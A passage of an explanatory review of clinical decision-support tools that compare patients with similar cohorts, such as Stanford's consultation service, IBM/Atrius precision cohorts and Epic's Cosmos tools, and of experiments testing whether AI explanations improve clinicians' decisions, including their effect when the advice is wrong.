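The team completed 83 of the 100 requests. The others failed because data were missing, too few patients matched, nobody could define the cohort, or the question needed an unsupported type of study. Half of the completed reports took five days or less, and 19 took 48 hours or less. This is fast for research but too slow for a patient like Mrs. Novak. Callahan and colleagues estimate that each consultation costs about $550, but they assume 20 consultations a week, far more than the service handled during the study.

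Of the 83 reports, 48 described what had happened to a group of patients and 35 compared treatments. For the comparisons, the team matched patients in two ways and reported both results. The simpler method matched only on age, sex, length of record and year of entry, so it would not have corrected for severity in the invented hospital.

The other method used propensity scores. A propensity score is the estimated probability that a patient would receive drug A, given what was in the record before treatment. In the invented hospital, it is 100/120, or 83%, for severe patients and 17% for mild ones. Pairing patients on A with patients on B who have the same score would give 20 severe pairs and 20 mild pairs. At the death rates in the table, about seven of the 40 matched patients on A would die (17.5%), compared with ten of the 40 on B (25%). A now correctly looks better. But matching discards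 160 of the 240 patients, and it cannot balance anything the record leaves out.

### How reliable the comparisons were

Callahan and colleagues tested their methods on pairs of drugs and outcomes that reference lists classify as unrelated. They found a statistically significant effect for 27 of 137 pairs (20%) from one list and 7 of 42 (17%) from another. Chance alone should produce about 5% at the threshold they used. Some pairs on the lists may be misclassified, but bias probably caused much of the excess.

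Callahan and colleagues also repeated the Stanford comparisons in the insurance databases. The results matched Stanford's for 40 of 59 outcomes in one database and 39 of 53 in the other, meaning that both analyses found a significant effect in the same direction or neither found one. They point out that randomised trials agree with each other about as often. However, if doctors everywhere give one treatment to sicker patients, analyses of several databases can produce the same wrong answer.

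The poster *Delivering on-demand evidence via an informatics consultation service*, by Callahan, Gombar and colleagues (2019), lists a further safeguard, the E-value. It measures how strong a hidden factor would have to be to explain away a result. If R is the ratio of two risks and is greater than 1, then

E = R + √[ R(R − 1) ]

In the invented hospital, R is 31/18, or 1.72, so E is about 2.8. A hidden factor could account for A's higher overall death rate if it were 2.8 times as common among patients on A and multiplied the risk of death by 2.8. Severe illness was five times as common among patients on A and multiplied the risk by at least four, so adjusting for it could reverse the result. An E-value helps a doctor judge whether a plausible hidden factor would be strong enough to explain a difference in death rates, but it cannot show whether such a factor exists.

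### What clinicians did with the reports

Almost all the clinicians who used the service would recommend it, according to its leader, Nigam Shah, quoted in *Data-powered consult service shown to help doctors diagnose illness, guide treatments* (Armitage, 2021). Twenty-four of the 53 users made more than one request. But the clinicians had chosen to use the service, so they may have been unusually receptive to it.

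Ten of the 83 reports changed patient care, including cases where clinicians only said they would treat a future patient differently. Fifty-two guided further research, and 27 had no clear consequence. The ten came from questions about hospital practice, laboratory tests, prognosis and rare diseases, and none came from the 33 requests about the outcomes of approved drugs or treatments for understudied groups. The service therefore provides little evidence that clinicians will change a prescription because of how similar patients fared.

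One of the ten concerned a child with mononeuritis multiplex, a disorder of several separate nerves. The team found 118 patients of similar age and listed their other diagnoses and their treatments, which included steroids, antibiotics and painkillers. After further tests, the doctors tried steroids and the child improved. Retelling can easily turn a description of treatments into a claim about how well they work, as when Armitage writes that the records showed that such children "were effectively treated with a steroid". Callahan and colleagues describe which treatments doctors had prescribed, not which worked best.

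Another consultation found that people who used a breathing mask for sleep apnoea had more heart, nerve and hormone complications than people who had surgery for it. Surgery may protect patients, but surgeons may also have chosen healthier patients to operate on.

Stanford's team later launched a company, Atropos Health, to offer the service nationally, according to Shah Lab's *Informatics Consultation Service at Stanford*.

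### Precision cohorts for three chronic conditions

*Personalized treatment options for chronic diseases using precision cohort analytics* (Ng, Kartoun and colleagues, 2021) describes how researchers at IBM and Atrius Health, a medical group in Massachusetts, automated the whole process for hypertension, type 2 diabetes and high cholesterol. They had more than 20 years of records from about 2.5 million patients. They compared "decision points" rather than whole patients. A decision point was a visit at which the condition was not under control and the doctor could have changed the treatment. They found 733,300 of these for hypertension, 171,203 for diabetes and 561,971 for high cholesterol.

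For each new patient, the software takes a few seconds to complete four steps:

1. Keep only the decision points that match the patient exactly on current drugs and a few key characteristics, such as being over 60.
2. Rank these by their similarity to the patient.
3. Choose a cut-off that leaves a reasonably large cohort, in which patients whose treatment changed resemble those whose treatment did not.
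4. Group the cohort by what the doctor did, and compare the share of each group whose condition was later under control with the share among patients who had no change of drug.

For one patient with hypertension, the exact match reduced about 733,000 decision points to 130,000, and the cut-off left 15,000.

The similarity measure is a distance, like the one for nearest neighbours, but the software learns the weights:

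D(xᵢ, xⱼ) = √[ (xᵢ − xⱼ)ᵀ W Wᵀ (xᵢ − xⱼ) ]

Here xᵢ and xⱼ list the features at two decision points, and the matrix W determines how much each feature, or combination of features, counts. For each disease, the software learns W from 50,000 decision points so that neighbours with the same outcome move closer together and those with different outcomes move apart. The candidate features included those that doctors should consider under guidelines for choosing a drug, because these are likely to cause confounding by indication.

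Ng and colleagues found that at least one option was significantly better than leaving the drugs unchanged at 75% of decision points in hypertension, 74% in diabetes and 85% in high cholesterol. In a companion study, *Precision population analytics* (2021), Tang, Miller and colleagues compared the treatment each patient received with the best option among similar patients.

| Condition | Decision points with a significantly better alternative | Under control with actual treatment | Expected with the best option |
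|---|---|---|---|
| Hypertension | 66.8% | 48.0% | 65.1% |
| Type 2 diabetes | 59.0% | 22.5% | 37.7% |
| High cholesterol | 83.5% | 31.7% | 75.3% |

The last column shows estimates of what would have happened, not observed outcomes. Suppose a doctor suspects that a patient is not taking her tablets, so does not prescribe another drug. Her blood pressure stays high, and the software counts this against "no change". The records did not show whether patients took their drugs, so the matching could not correct for this. They also lacked doses, so a doctor who doubled a dose appeared to have changed nothing.

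The method may also bias results towards changing drugs. In the hypertension analysis, a reading taken the day after the visit could count as the outcome for a patient whose drugs stayed the same, while patients given a new drug had at least two weeks to improve. The researchers checked that patients with and without a change were alike, but this does not ensure that those who started one drug resembled those who started another. Picking the option that looks best among several also tends to exaggerate its benefit, just as picking the most extreme cohort exaggerates its death rate.

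The cohorts are also smaller than they seem, because the hypertension data contain between four and five decision points per patient. In the retrospective test, the software removed only the visit being tested, so a patient's own earlier and later visits could count as "similar patients". Treating repeated visits as independent makes differences look more certain than they are.

Even an unbiased comparison would show only which drug best controls a measurement, not which one prevents strokes or causes the fewest side effects. The diabetes trials that Dennis and colleagues used provide firmer evidence about drug choice because researchers assigned the drugs at random.

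In a pilot study, primary care physicians used the hypertension and diabetes versions during visits. The screen showed a flow diagram in which each branch was a treatment, thicker branches stood for more decision points, and colours showed whether control was better or worse than with no change in treatment. Ng and colleagues report that the physicians understood the diagram accurately, but give no figures for this and no results for prescriptions or patients' health. They call for a prospective evaluation and tests in other health systems.

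### Epic's Best Care Choices and Look-Alikes

Epic, the largest vendor of electronic health records, is applying the idea on a far larger scale. Epic's *Cosmos* page describes a database of de-identified records from 310 million patients and 2,336 hospitals. Tools that use the database during care include Best Care Choices, Look-Alikes and growth charts for children with particular diseases.

Best Care Choices for My Patient is meant to show how similar patients responded to the treatments a doctor is considering. In Healthcare Innovation's *Epic to Pilot Decision Support Tools Using Real-World Data*, Epic director Johnston Thayer gave the example of Charlie, a man with newly diagnosed hypertension. Charlie's doctor would see how other doctors had treated similar patients and how much those patients' blood pressure fell, if at all. Thayer said similarity would be based on factors including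 age, other illnesses and previous treatments.

These public descriptions do not cover how the software weights those factors, how many patients it requires or whether it adjusts for the reasons doctors chose each drug. Yet the company encourages causal conclusions. In WisBusiness' *Epic rolling out personalized care data tool this summer*, Epic vice president Phil Lindemann describes finding what led to the fewest strokes or heart attacks among similar patients, "and maybe we'll pick that medication instead". Choosing a drug this way is sound only if the patients on each drug were otherwise comparable. A database of 310 million people makes it easier to find patients like Charlie, but it may not record why their doctors chose one drug over another.

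Look-Alikes has the more modest goal of finding patients with a similar rare condition or unusual set of symptoms and putting the doctor in touch with clinicians who have treated them. The doctor can ask why a colleague chose a treatment, which a table of outcomes cannot show. But the colleague may have seen only one such patient, so the advice is still anecdotal.

It is unclear how many clinicians use either tool. Epic announced a pilot of the treatment tool in *‘Best Care’ Will Use Real-World Data from Cosmos for Clinical Decision Support* (2022), and Lindemann later said that care providers in Indiana would be among the first to try it. As of 2026, Epic's website describes its Cosmos features as recently released and still in development, and does not list the hospitals that use them. The 2,336 hospitals in the Cosmos community do not necessarily all use the treatment tool. The University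 of Wisconsin–Madison's course for physicians, *Physician SmartUser Introduction to Cosmos* (2026), teaches how the database supports everyday decisions, but its outline mentions neither tool.

There appears to be no published independent evaluation of Best Care Choices or Look-Alikes. Epic lists 269 publications that used Cosmos data, which shows that researchers find the database useful but isn't evidence that the tools improve treatment. In *AI for clinical decision support*, the physician Robert Wachter (2025) still writes that Epic will be able to mine Cosmos for treatment strategies "over time".

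A randomised trial could test such a tool even if the tool's comparisons might be confounded, because the trial would measure whether patients do better when their doctors use it. Cleveland Clinic (2025) announced such a trial of its own software, which helps doctors choose blood pressure drugs from within the patient's record. The trial would compare the software with doctors' usual choice of drugs. The clinic says early results show roughly a 20% improvement in blood pressure control, but its announcement does not describe a comparison group for those results.

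## Whether explanations improve clinicians' decisions

A trial like Cleveland Clinic's compares doctors who have a tool with doctors who do not, so it can show whether the tool as a whole helps, but not whether an explanation adds anything to the prediction. To find that out, researchers have to measure decisions rather than rely on interviews and ratings, because clinicians may like an explanation that leaves their decisions unchanged or makes them worse.

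### What a fair test compares

A fair test compares the decisions clinicians make without the model, with the prediction alone, and with the prediction plus an explanation. It must include cases where the model is wrong. The table shows invented results for the share of correct decisions.

| What clinicians see | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No model | 70% | 70% |
| Prediction alone | 80% | 60% |
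| Prediction and explanation | 88% | 45% |

A study that used only correct predictions would find that the explanation improved accuracy by 8 points. But the explanation also makes clinicians worse at catching the model's mistakes, so its overall effect depends on how often the model is right. The explanation raises overall accuracy from 76% to about 79% in a hospital where the model is right in 80% of cases, but lowers it from 72% to about 71% where the model is right in only 60%.

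Some studies don't test how explanations affect clinicians' decisions when the AI's advice is wrong. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* tested only correct advice, which the paper acknowledges as a limitation.

Risk estimates are harder to test this way because one patient's outcome cannot show that an estimate was wrong. A one-in-seven risk for Mrs. Novak could be correct whether or not she deteriorates. Many experiments therefore use decisions that experts can agree on, such as a diagnosis or a choice of drug, and include deliberately wrong advice.

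### Biased models and heat maps

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan published a large experiment of this kind in JAMA in 2023. They recruited 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants and showed them descriptions and chest X-rays of patients with acute respiratory failure. The participants judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. They saw two cases without AI, three with predictions from a standard model and three with predictions from a deliberately biased one. About half of them, chosen at random, also saw heat maps showing which parts of the X-ray the model had used.

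*Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, by Malcom and Smith, describes a biased model that predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over. The heat maps explaining its predictions highlighted irrelevant information, such as these patients' low bone density. A clinician who understood such a map had a good reason to reject the prediction.

Without AI, the clinicians' accuracy was 73%. The table shows how many percentage points it rose or fell with each display.

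| Model | Prediction alone | Prediction and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The heat maps recovered only about 2 of the 11 points lost to the biased model, and they may not have helped at all, since the 95% interval runs from a further loss of 2.7 points to a recovery of 7.2. As a rough estimate from the averages, showing predictions alone would do more harm than good if more than about a fifth of them were biased in this way. With heat maps, the limit would be about a third.

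Jabbour thinks clinicians have to understand what an explanation means. Low bone density suggests old age, so clinicians had to work out that the model was using age and then recognise this as a mistake. A cohort defined by the rule "aged 80 or over" would make the shortcut explicit and might be easier to reject, but the experiment did not include one.

### Wrong advice about antidepressants

*How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* (Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues, 2021) tested several kinds of explanation on 220 clinicians, mostly psychiatrists. Each clinician chose an antidepressant in 17 scenarios, five without advice and 12 with a simulated recommendation. Five experts had rated each drug for each patient as a best choice (1 point), a fair one (0.5) or a poor one (0). Two-thirds of the recommendations were best choices and the rest were poor ones.

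Some recommendations came without an explanation. Others came with a placebo explanation, which said only that the advice was based on the patient's diagnosis codes. A third version listed four features of the patient's history, and a fourth gave prescribing rules, such as favouring sedating drugs for people with insomnia. The clinicians scored an average of 0.357 without a recommendation.

| Explanation | Score with correct advice | Score with incorrect advice |
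|---|---|---|
| None | 0.394 | 0.298 |
| Placebo | 0.357 | 0.311 |
| Features | 0.397 | 0.262 |
| Prescribing rules | 0.390 | 0.327 |

Across the scenarios with advice, the clinicians' average score was 0.356, about the same as without advice. They would have scored 0.667 if they had followed every recommendation. They therefore ignored much of the good advice, but the bad advice still made their choices worse.

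Clinicians scored lowest when incorrect advice came with a list of features, significantly below their score without advice. The short, readable list therefore did not protect them from a bad recommendation. The differences between the explanations were not significant, so this result does not prove that the list was worse than the same advice without an explanation.

The clinicians did not notice that incorrect advice had made their decisions worse. Their average confidence was 3.67 out of 5 without advice and 3.62 with incorrect advice. Their opinions of the system also poorly predicted how they used it. Those who knew more about machine learning tended to rate the recommendations as more helpful, but the most knowledgeable group chose the recommended drug only 5% of the time, compared with 34% for those who knew nothing about machine learning.

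Jacobs and colleagues labelled each recommendation as coming from a different model, so participants could not learn how much to trust any one model. Clinicians who use the same tool for months might do better.

### Faster agreement with a Covid-19 tool

Wysocki, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals*, studied CORONET, a tool that helps staff decide whether to admit a cancer patient who has Covid-19. Twenty-three health professionals considered ten invented patients. For the first five, they saw a recommendation and a severity score from 0 to 3. For the other five, they also saw a SHAP chart of the contributing features and a plot of all the patients used to develop the model, coloured by outcome.

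CORONET was wrong about one patient in each set. Both needed admission because of recent chemotherapy, but CORONET's recommendations are based only on the severity of Covid-19, so it recommended discharge. Fifteen of the 23 participants wrongly discharged the patient when the tool gave no explanation, and 11 did so when it gave one. When the tool was right, nearly nine in ten decisions were correct.

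The drop from 15 to 11 is weak evidence that the explanation helped, because the two patients were different and everyone saw them in the same order. Neither chart could have shown information that the model left out. A cohort of Covid-19 patients with similar readings would also have left it out, unless the rule for selecting them included recent chemotherapy.

The timings suggest confirmation bias. With explanations, the median time per case fell from 48 to 38 seconds when participants agreed with the tool and rose from 61 to 84 seconds when they disagreed. The explained cases came last, so practice could explain the faster agreement but not the slower disagreement. However, the slowdown was not statistically significant. Wysocki and colleagues see the slowdown as a benefit because a clinician who stops to think is less likely to follow the tool automatically.

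After seeing explanations, about a third of participants were more satisfied with the tool and about a quarter were less satisfied. Thirteen said they had no better understanding of when and why the tool made mistakes, and about one in six said they understood this less well.

### Explanations in clinical language

Clinicians often find SHAP charts hard to read, so *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (2025) tested whether adding a written clinical explanation helps. The participants were 63 surgeons and physicians who had ordered blood products before operations. They made decisions before and after seeing a system's advice. The system gave its result alone, with a SHAP chart, or with both a SHAP chart and a clinical explanation. The advice was most persuasive when it included the clinical explanation.

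The study measured this with the weight of advice:

Weight of advice = (final decision − first decision) / (advice − first decision)

A weight of 0 means the doctor ignored the advice, and 1 means the doctor adopted it completely. Among senior doctors, the average weight was 0.34 with only the result, 0.57 with SHAP, and 0.73 with the clinical explanation. Among residents, the averages were 0.51, 0.59, and 0.73, respectively.

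A persuasive explanation is useful only if the advice is good. Suppose a patient needs two units of blood, the doctor first orders two, and the system wrongly advises six. If the doctor gives the advice a weight of 0.34, the order would rise to about 3.4 units. With a weight of 0.73, it would rise to about 4.9, so a clearer explanation would cause a larger mistake. *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* calls this kind of problem the "white box paradox", in which a persuasive explanation can create unwarranted trust in bad advice.

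Explanations do not always make a model's advice more persuasive. In *The influence of explainable vs non-explainable clinical decision support systems*, 32 physicians each estimated the chance of survival for 59 patients. The median weight of advice, which measures how far physicians moved their estimates toward the system's, was 0.35 without an explanation and 0.31 with one.

*Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (He, Ying and colleagues, 2026) measured how far clinicians' insulin doses differed from an expert panel's. Eight clinicians chose doses for 40 cases. The average difference was 1.14 units without AI, 1.01 with an AI-recommended dose, and 0.89 with the recommendation and an explanation that doctors had helped to refine. The difference with the explanation was significantly smaller than without AI, but not significantly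 smaller than with the recommendation alone. The clinicians saw the same cases each time, at least a week apart, so some of the improvement may have come from practice.

Their confidence rose more clearly, from 7.18 out of 10 without AI to 7.79 with the dose and 8.49 with the explanation. He and colleagues then turned the explanations for ten cases into nonsense by shuffling the features and their contributions. The benefit shrank or reversed, especially for junior doctors, who had gained the most from good explanations. This is good evidence that clinicians read explanations and are not merely reassured by seeing one.

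Other recent trials are too small to show whether explanations improve clinicians' decisions. *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026) reports a 10% rise in accuracy among eight participants in nephrology, which could easily be due to chance.

In trials of language-model assistants, it is also hard to separate the effect of the reasons from the effect of the answer, because a chatbot can give both in the same reply. In the study behind Stanford HAI's *Can AI Improve Medical Diagnostic Accuracy?* (2024), ChatGPT-4 and 50 physicians diagnosed cases based on real patients, and the researchers also tested the chatbot as an aid to physicians. Comparing doctors with and without the chatbot measures the combined effect. To find out what the reasons add, researchers would need a version that gives only the answer.

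### More trust without better judgement

*How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust* (Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues, 2024) reviewed ten studies. Explanations increased trust in five and had no significant effect in three. In the other two, the result depended on the explanation. All ten studies had at least a moderate risk of bias, and one included only two physicians.

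More trust is not necessarily better. In one of the ten studies, 41 practitioners made decisions about chemotherapy. They were more inclined to accept recommendations that came with explanations, but the explanations did not help them identify incorrect recommendations.

Trust can also depend more on whether the clinician agrees with the model than on how certain the model is. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, explanations increased clinicians' trust by about 18%, but the average trust score was 7.55 when they agreed with the system's diagnosis and 4.8 when they disagreed. Trust did not vary with the system's displayed confidence, averaging 6.95 for high-confidence predictions and 6.96 for low-confidence ones. If clinicians treat a cohort's confidence interval in the same way, displaying it will not make them more cautious about small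 cohorts.

In Ud Din and colleagues' review of medical imaging, 23 of the 34 studies that explicitly measured decisions reported a benefit. But many studies compared clinicians who had both a prediction and an explanation with clinicians who had neither. One of the better studies measured what the explanation added to the prediction. Thirty-five neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans, and their accuracy was 82.5% without AI, 87.7% with a prediction, and 88.5% with both a prediction and a heat map. The prediction accounted for most of the improvement, and the further increase with the heat map was not significant.

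Only six of the review's 51 studies explicitly tested whether explanations make clinicians less likely to accept the AI's mistakes. Two found a benefit, two found harm, one found no effect and one had mixed results. In one of the studies that found harm, clinicians followed the AI's advice 86% of the time even when researchers had deliberately made it wrong. Both studies that found a benefit used displays designed to make readers question the advice. One was the experiment by Cabitza and colleagues that showed similar cases for two diagnoses instead of giving advice.

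### The missing experiment on cohorts

No published experiment appears to have measured clinicians' decisions when they see a cohort with its size and outcomes. The experiments above mostly tested heat maps, lists of features, SHAP charts and short written reasons.

The closest substitute is CORONET's plot of past patients. A star marked the current patient's place among them, and the colours showed that some people with low scores had died. Participants found the plot about as easy to interpret and as convincing as the SHAP chart. But the plot showed everyone used to develop the model rather than a group selected by a stated rule. Participants also saw it together with the SHAP chart, so the study cannot separate the effects of the two.

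In two other studies, doctors saw what their colleagues had done. Some of the sepsis displays by Sivaraman and colleagues showed whether doctors had mostly chosen one treatment for similar patients or had been inconsistent, but the researchers did not measure whether this improved decisions. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, intensive care doctors chose doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure. Depending on the patient, they received no extra information, information from other doctors, an AI recommendation, or an AI recommendation with the most important features. Researchers could run almost exactly the missing experiment by replacing the information from other doctors with a cohort's outcomes.

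Evidence is mixed on using individual past patients as explanations. The chemotherapy practitioners found these examples easier to understand than most other explanations, but seven of the ten oncologists interviewed by Anjara and colleagues were confused or misled by them.

Zheng estimates that one research group could test each of the proposal's hypotheses, including the one about clinicians' decisions, within a few months. An experiment could also vary the cohort's size by showing clinicians the same 15% risk for Mrs. Novak with no cohort, with a cohort in which 3 of 20 past patients deteriorated, or with one in which 300 of 2,000 did. The 95% interval is 5% to 36% for the small cohort and 13.5% to 16.6% for the large one, which is a good statistical reason to give the large one more weight.

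A fourth version should show 2,000 patients who are clearly unlike her, for example because they are all under 40. If clinicians find this cohort as convincing as the suitable one, they are responding to its size rather than its relevance.

Such an experiment could also test what happens when software withholds a cohort that does not fit the patient. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) studied a system that withholds some of its predictions. According to its full title, this reduced the harm from automation bias overall but increased false negatives, in which clinicians miss a condition that is present. A doctor who reads "no comparable patients" might likewise feel reassured, although the message means only that the records cannot help.

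### Explanations during a working day

Clinicians at work can ignore the screen, unlike participants in an experiment, who have agreed to look at it. Interviews in Rosenbacke and colleagues' review suggest that some clinicians skip explanations because they lack interest, or because the explanations delay the decision or seem repetitive, complicated or irrelevant. Others read explanations but use them only to confirm what they already think.

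Even short explanations take up time when alerts are frequent. If a ward gets 40 alerts a day and each explanation takes 30 seconds to read, staff spend 20 minutes a day reading them. If 14% of the alerts come before a deterioration, as with eCARTv5's highest scores, about 17 of those minutes are spent on patients who will not deteriorate within a day. Better explanations do not reduce the number of false alarms, and the intensive care staff interviewed by Rahman and colleagues warned that too many false alarms would destroy their trust and cause alarm fatigue, in which people stop responding to alerts.

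Developers also have to decide where to put the explanation. One Australian nurse suggested showing the prediction directly above the patient's vital signs so staff could read them together, then wondered whether staff would want an explanation at all. The insulin system, in use at Zhongshan Hospital in Shanghai since December 2022, shows a recommended dose first, and doctors can press a button to see the ten most important reasons. This keeps the first screen short, but a doctor who agrees with a wrong dose has little reason to press the button. Everyone in the experiment saw the explanations, so its results may not apply to doctors who don't open them.

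In Ud Din and colleagues' review, the best evidence from live use comes from an emergency department where 45 physicians received predictions with heat maps while treating patients. The model was accurate, but the physicians did not change their diagnoses. They may have ignored the system or already reached the same conclusions.

None of these studies measured how often staff open the explanations in a working sepsis or deterioration tool. Hospitals could get this information from their software's logs, but the logs would not show whether staff understood the explanations. *Over-Relying on Reliance* (2025) criticises the focus on whether clinicians follow AI advice and calls for more realistic evaluations. It cites a study of patient outcomes at several sites after they introduced TREWS, an early warning system for sepsis. Patient outcomes matter more than how often staff open explanations,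 but a study of a whole system cannot show how much its explanations contributed to those outcomes.

### Experience or explanation

Blackman and Veerapen note in their review that some researchers argue clinicians need accurate and reliable tools more than explanations. Several interview studies support this view. Eleven of the 14 Australian clinicians linked trust to repeated use, consistent performance or accurate predictions. Rahman and colleagues conclude that explanations matter most when a tool is new, and less as users learn how well it works. Clinicians in *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support*, a study of HIV care, expected to come to trust the system by using it alongside their own judgement for a while. The Danish psychologists interviewed by Kelly and colleagues wanted continuing data on how well the model performed.

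These are mostly expectations, not observations of trust growing. Personal experience is also a small sample. If a doctor remembers 50 high scores and seven were followed by deterioration, the observed rate is 14%, with a 95% confidence interval of 7% to 26%. The doctor's own actions also affect this rate, because a patient who recovers after prompt treatment looks like a false alarm. A hospital's records include many more patients, so local validation is a much better basis for trust than one person's memory.

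Supporters of explanation can reply that a new tool has no local track record. In *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, a study of acute care, 79% of respondents said that understanding how AI produces its output increases their trust, while 47% agreed that AI systems are reliable and accurate. The HIV clinicians also wanted to know why the system rated a patient as high risk, so they could decide whether and how to act.

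If a model has no track record, a hospital can run it in the background for several months and compare its predictions with outcomes before anyone acts on them. This would still not settle a disagreement about a single patient such as Mrs. Novak, but an explanation may help.
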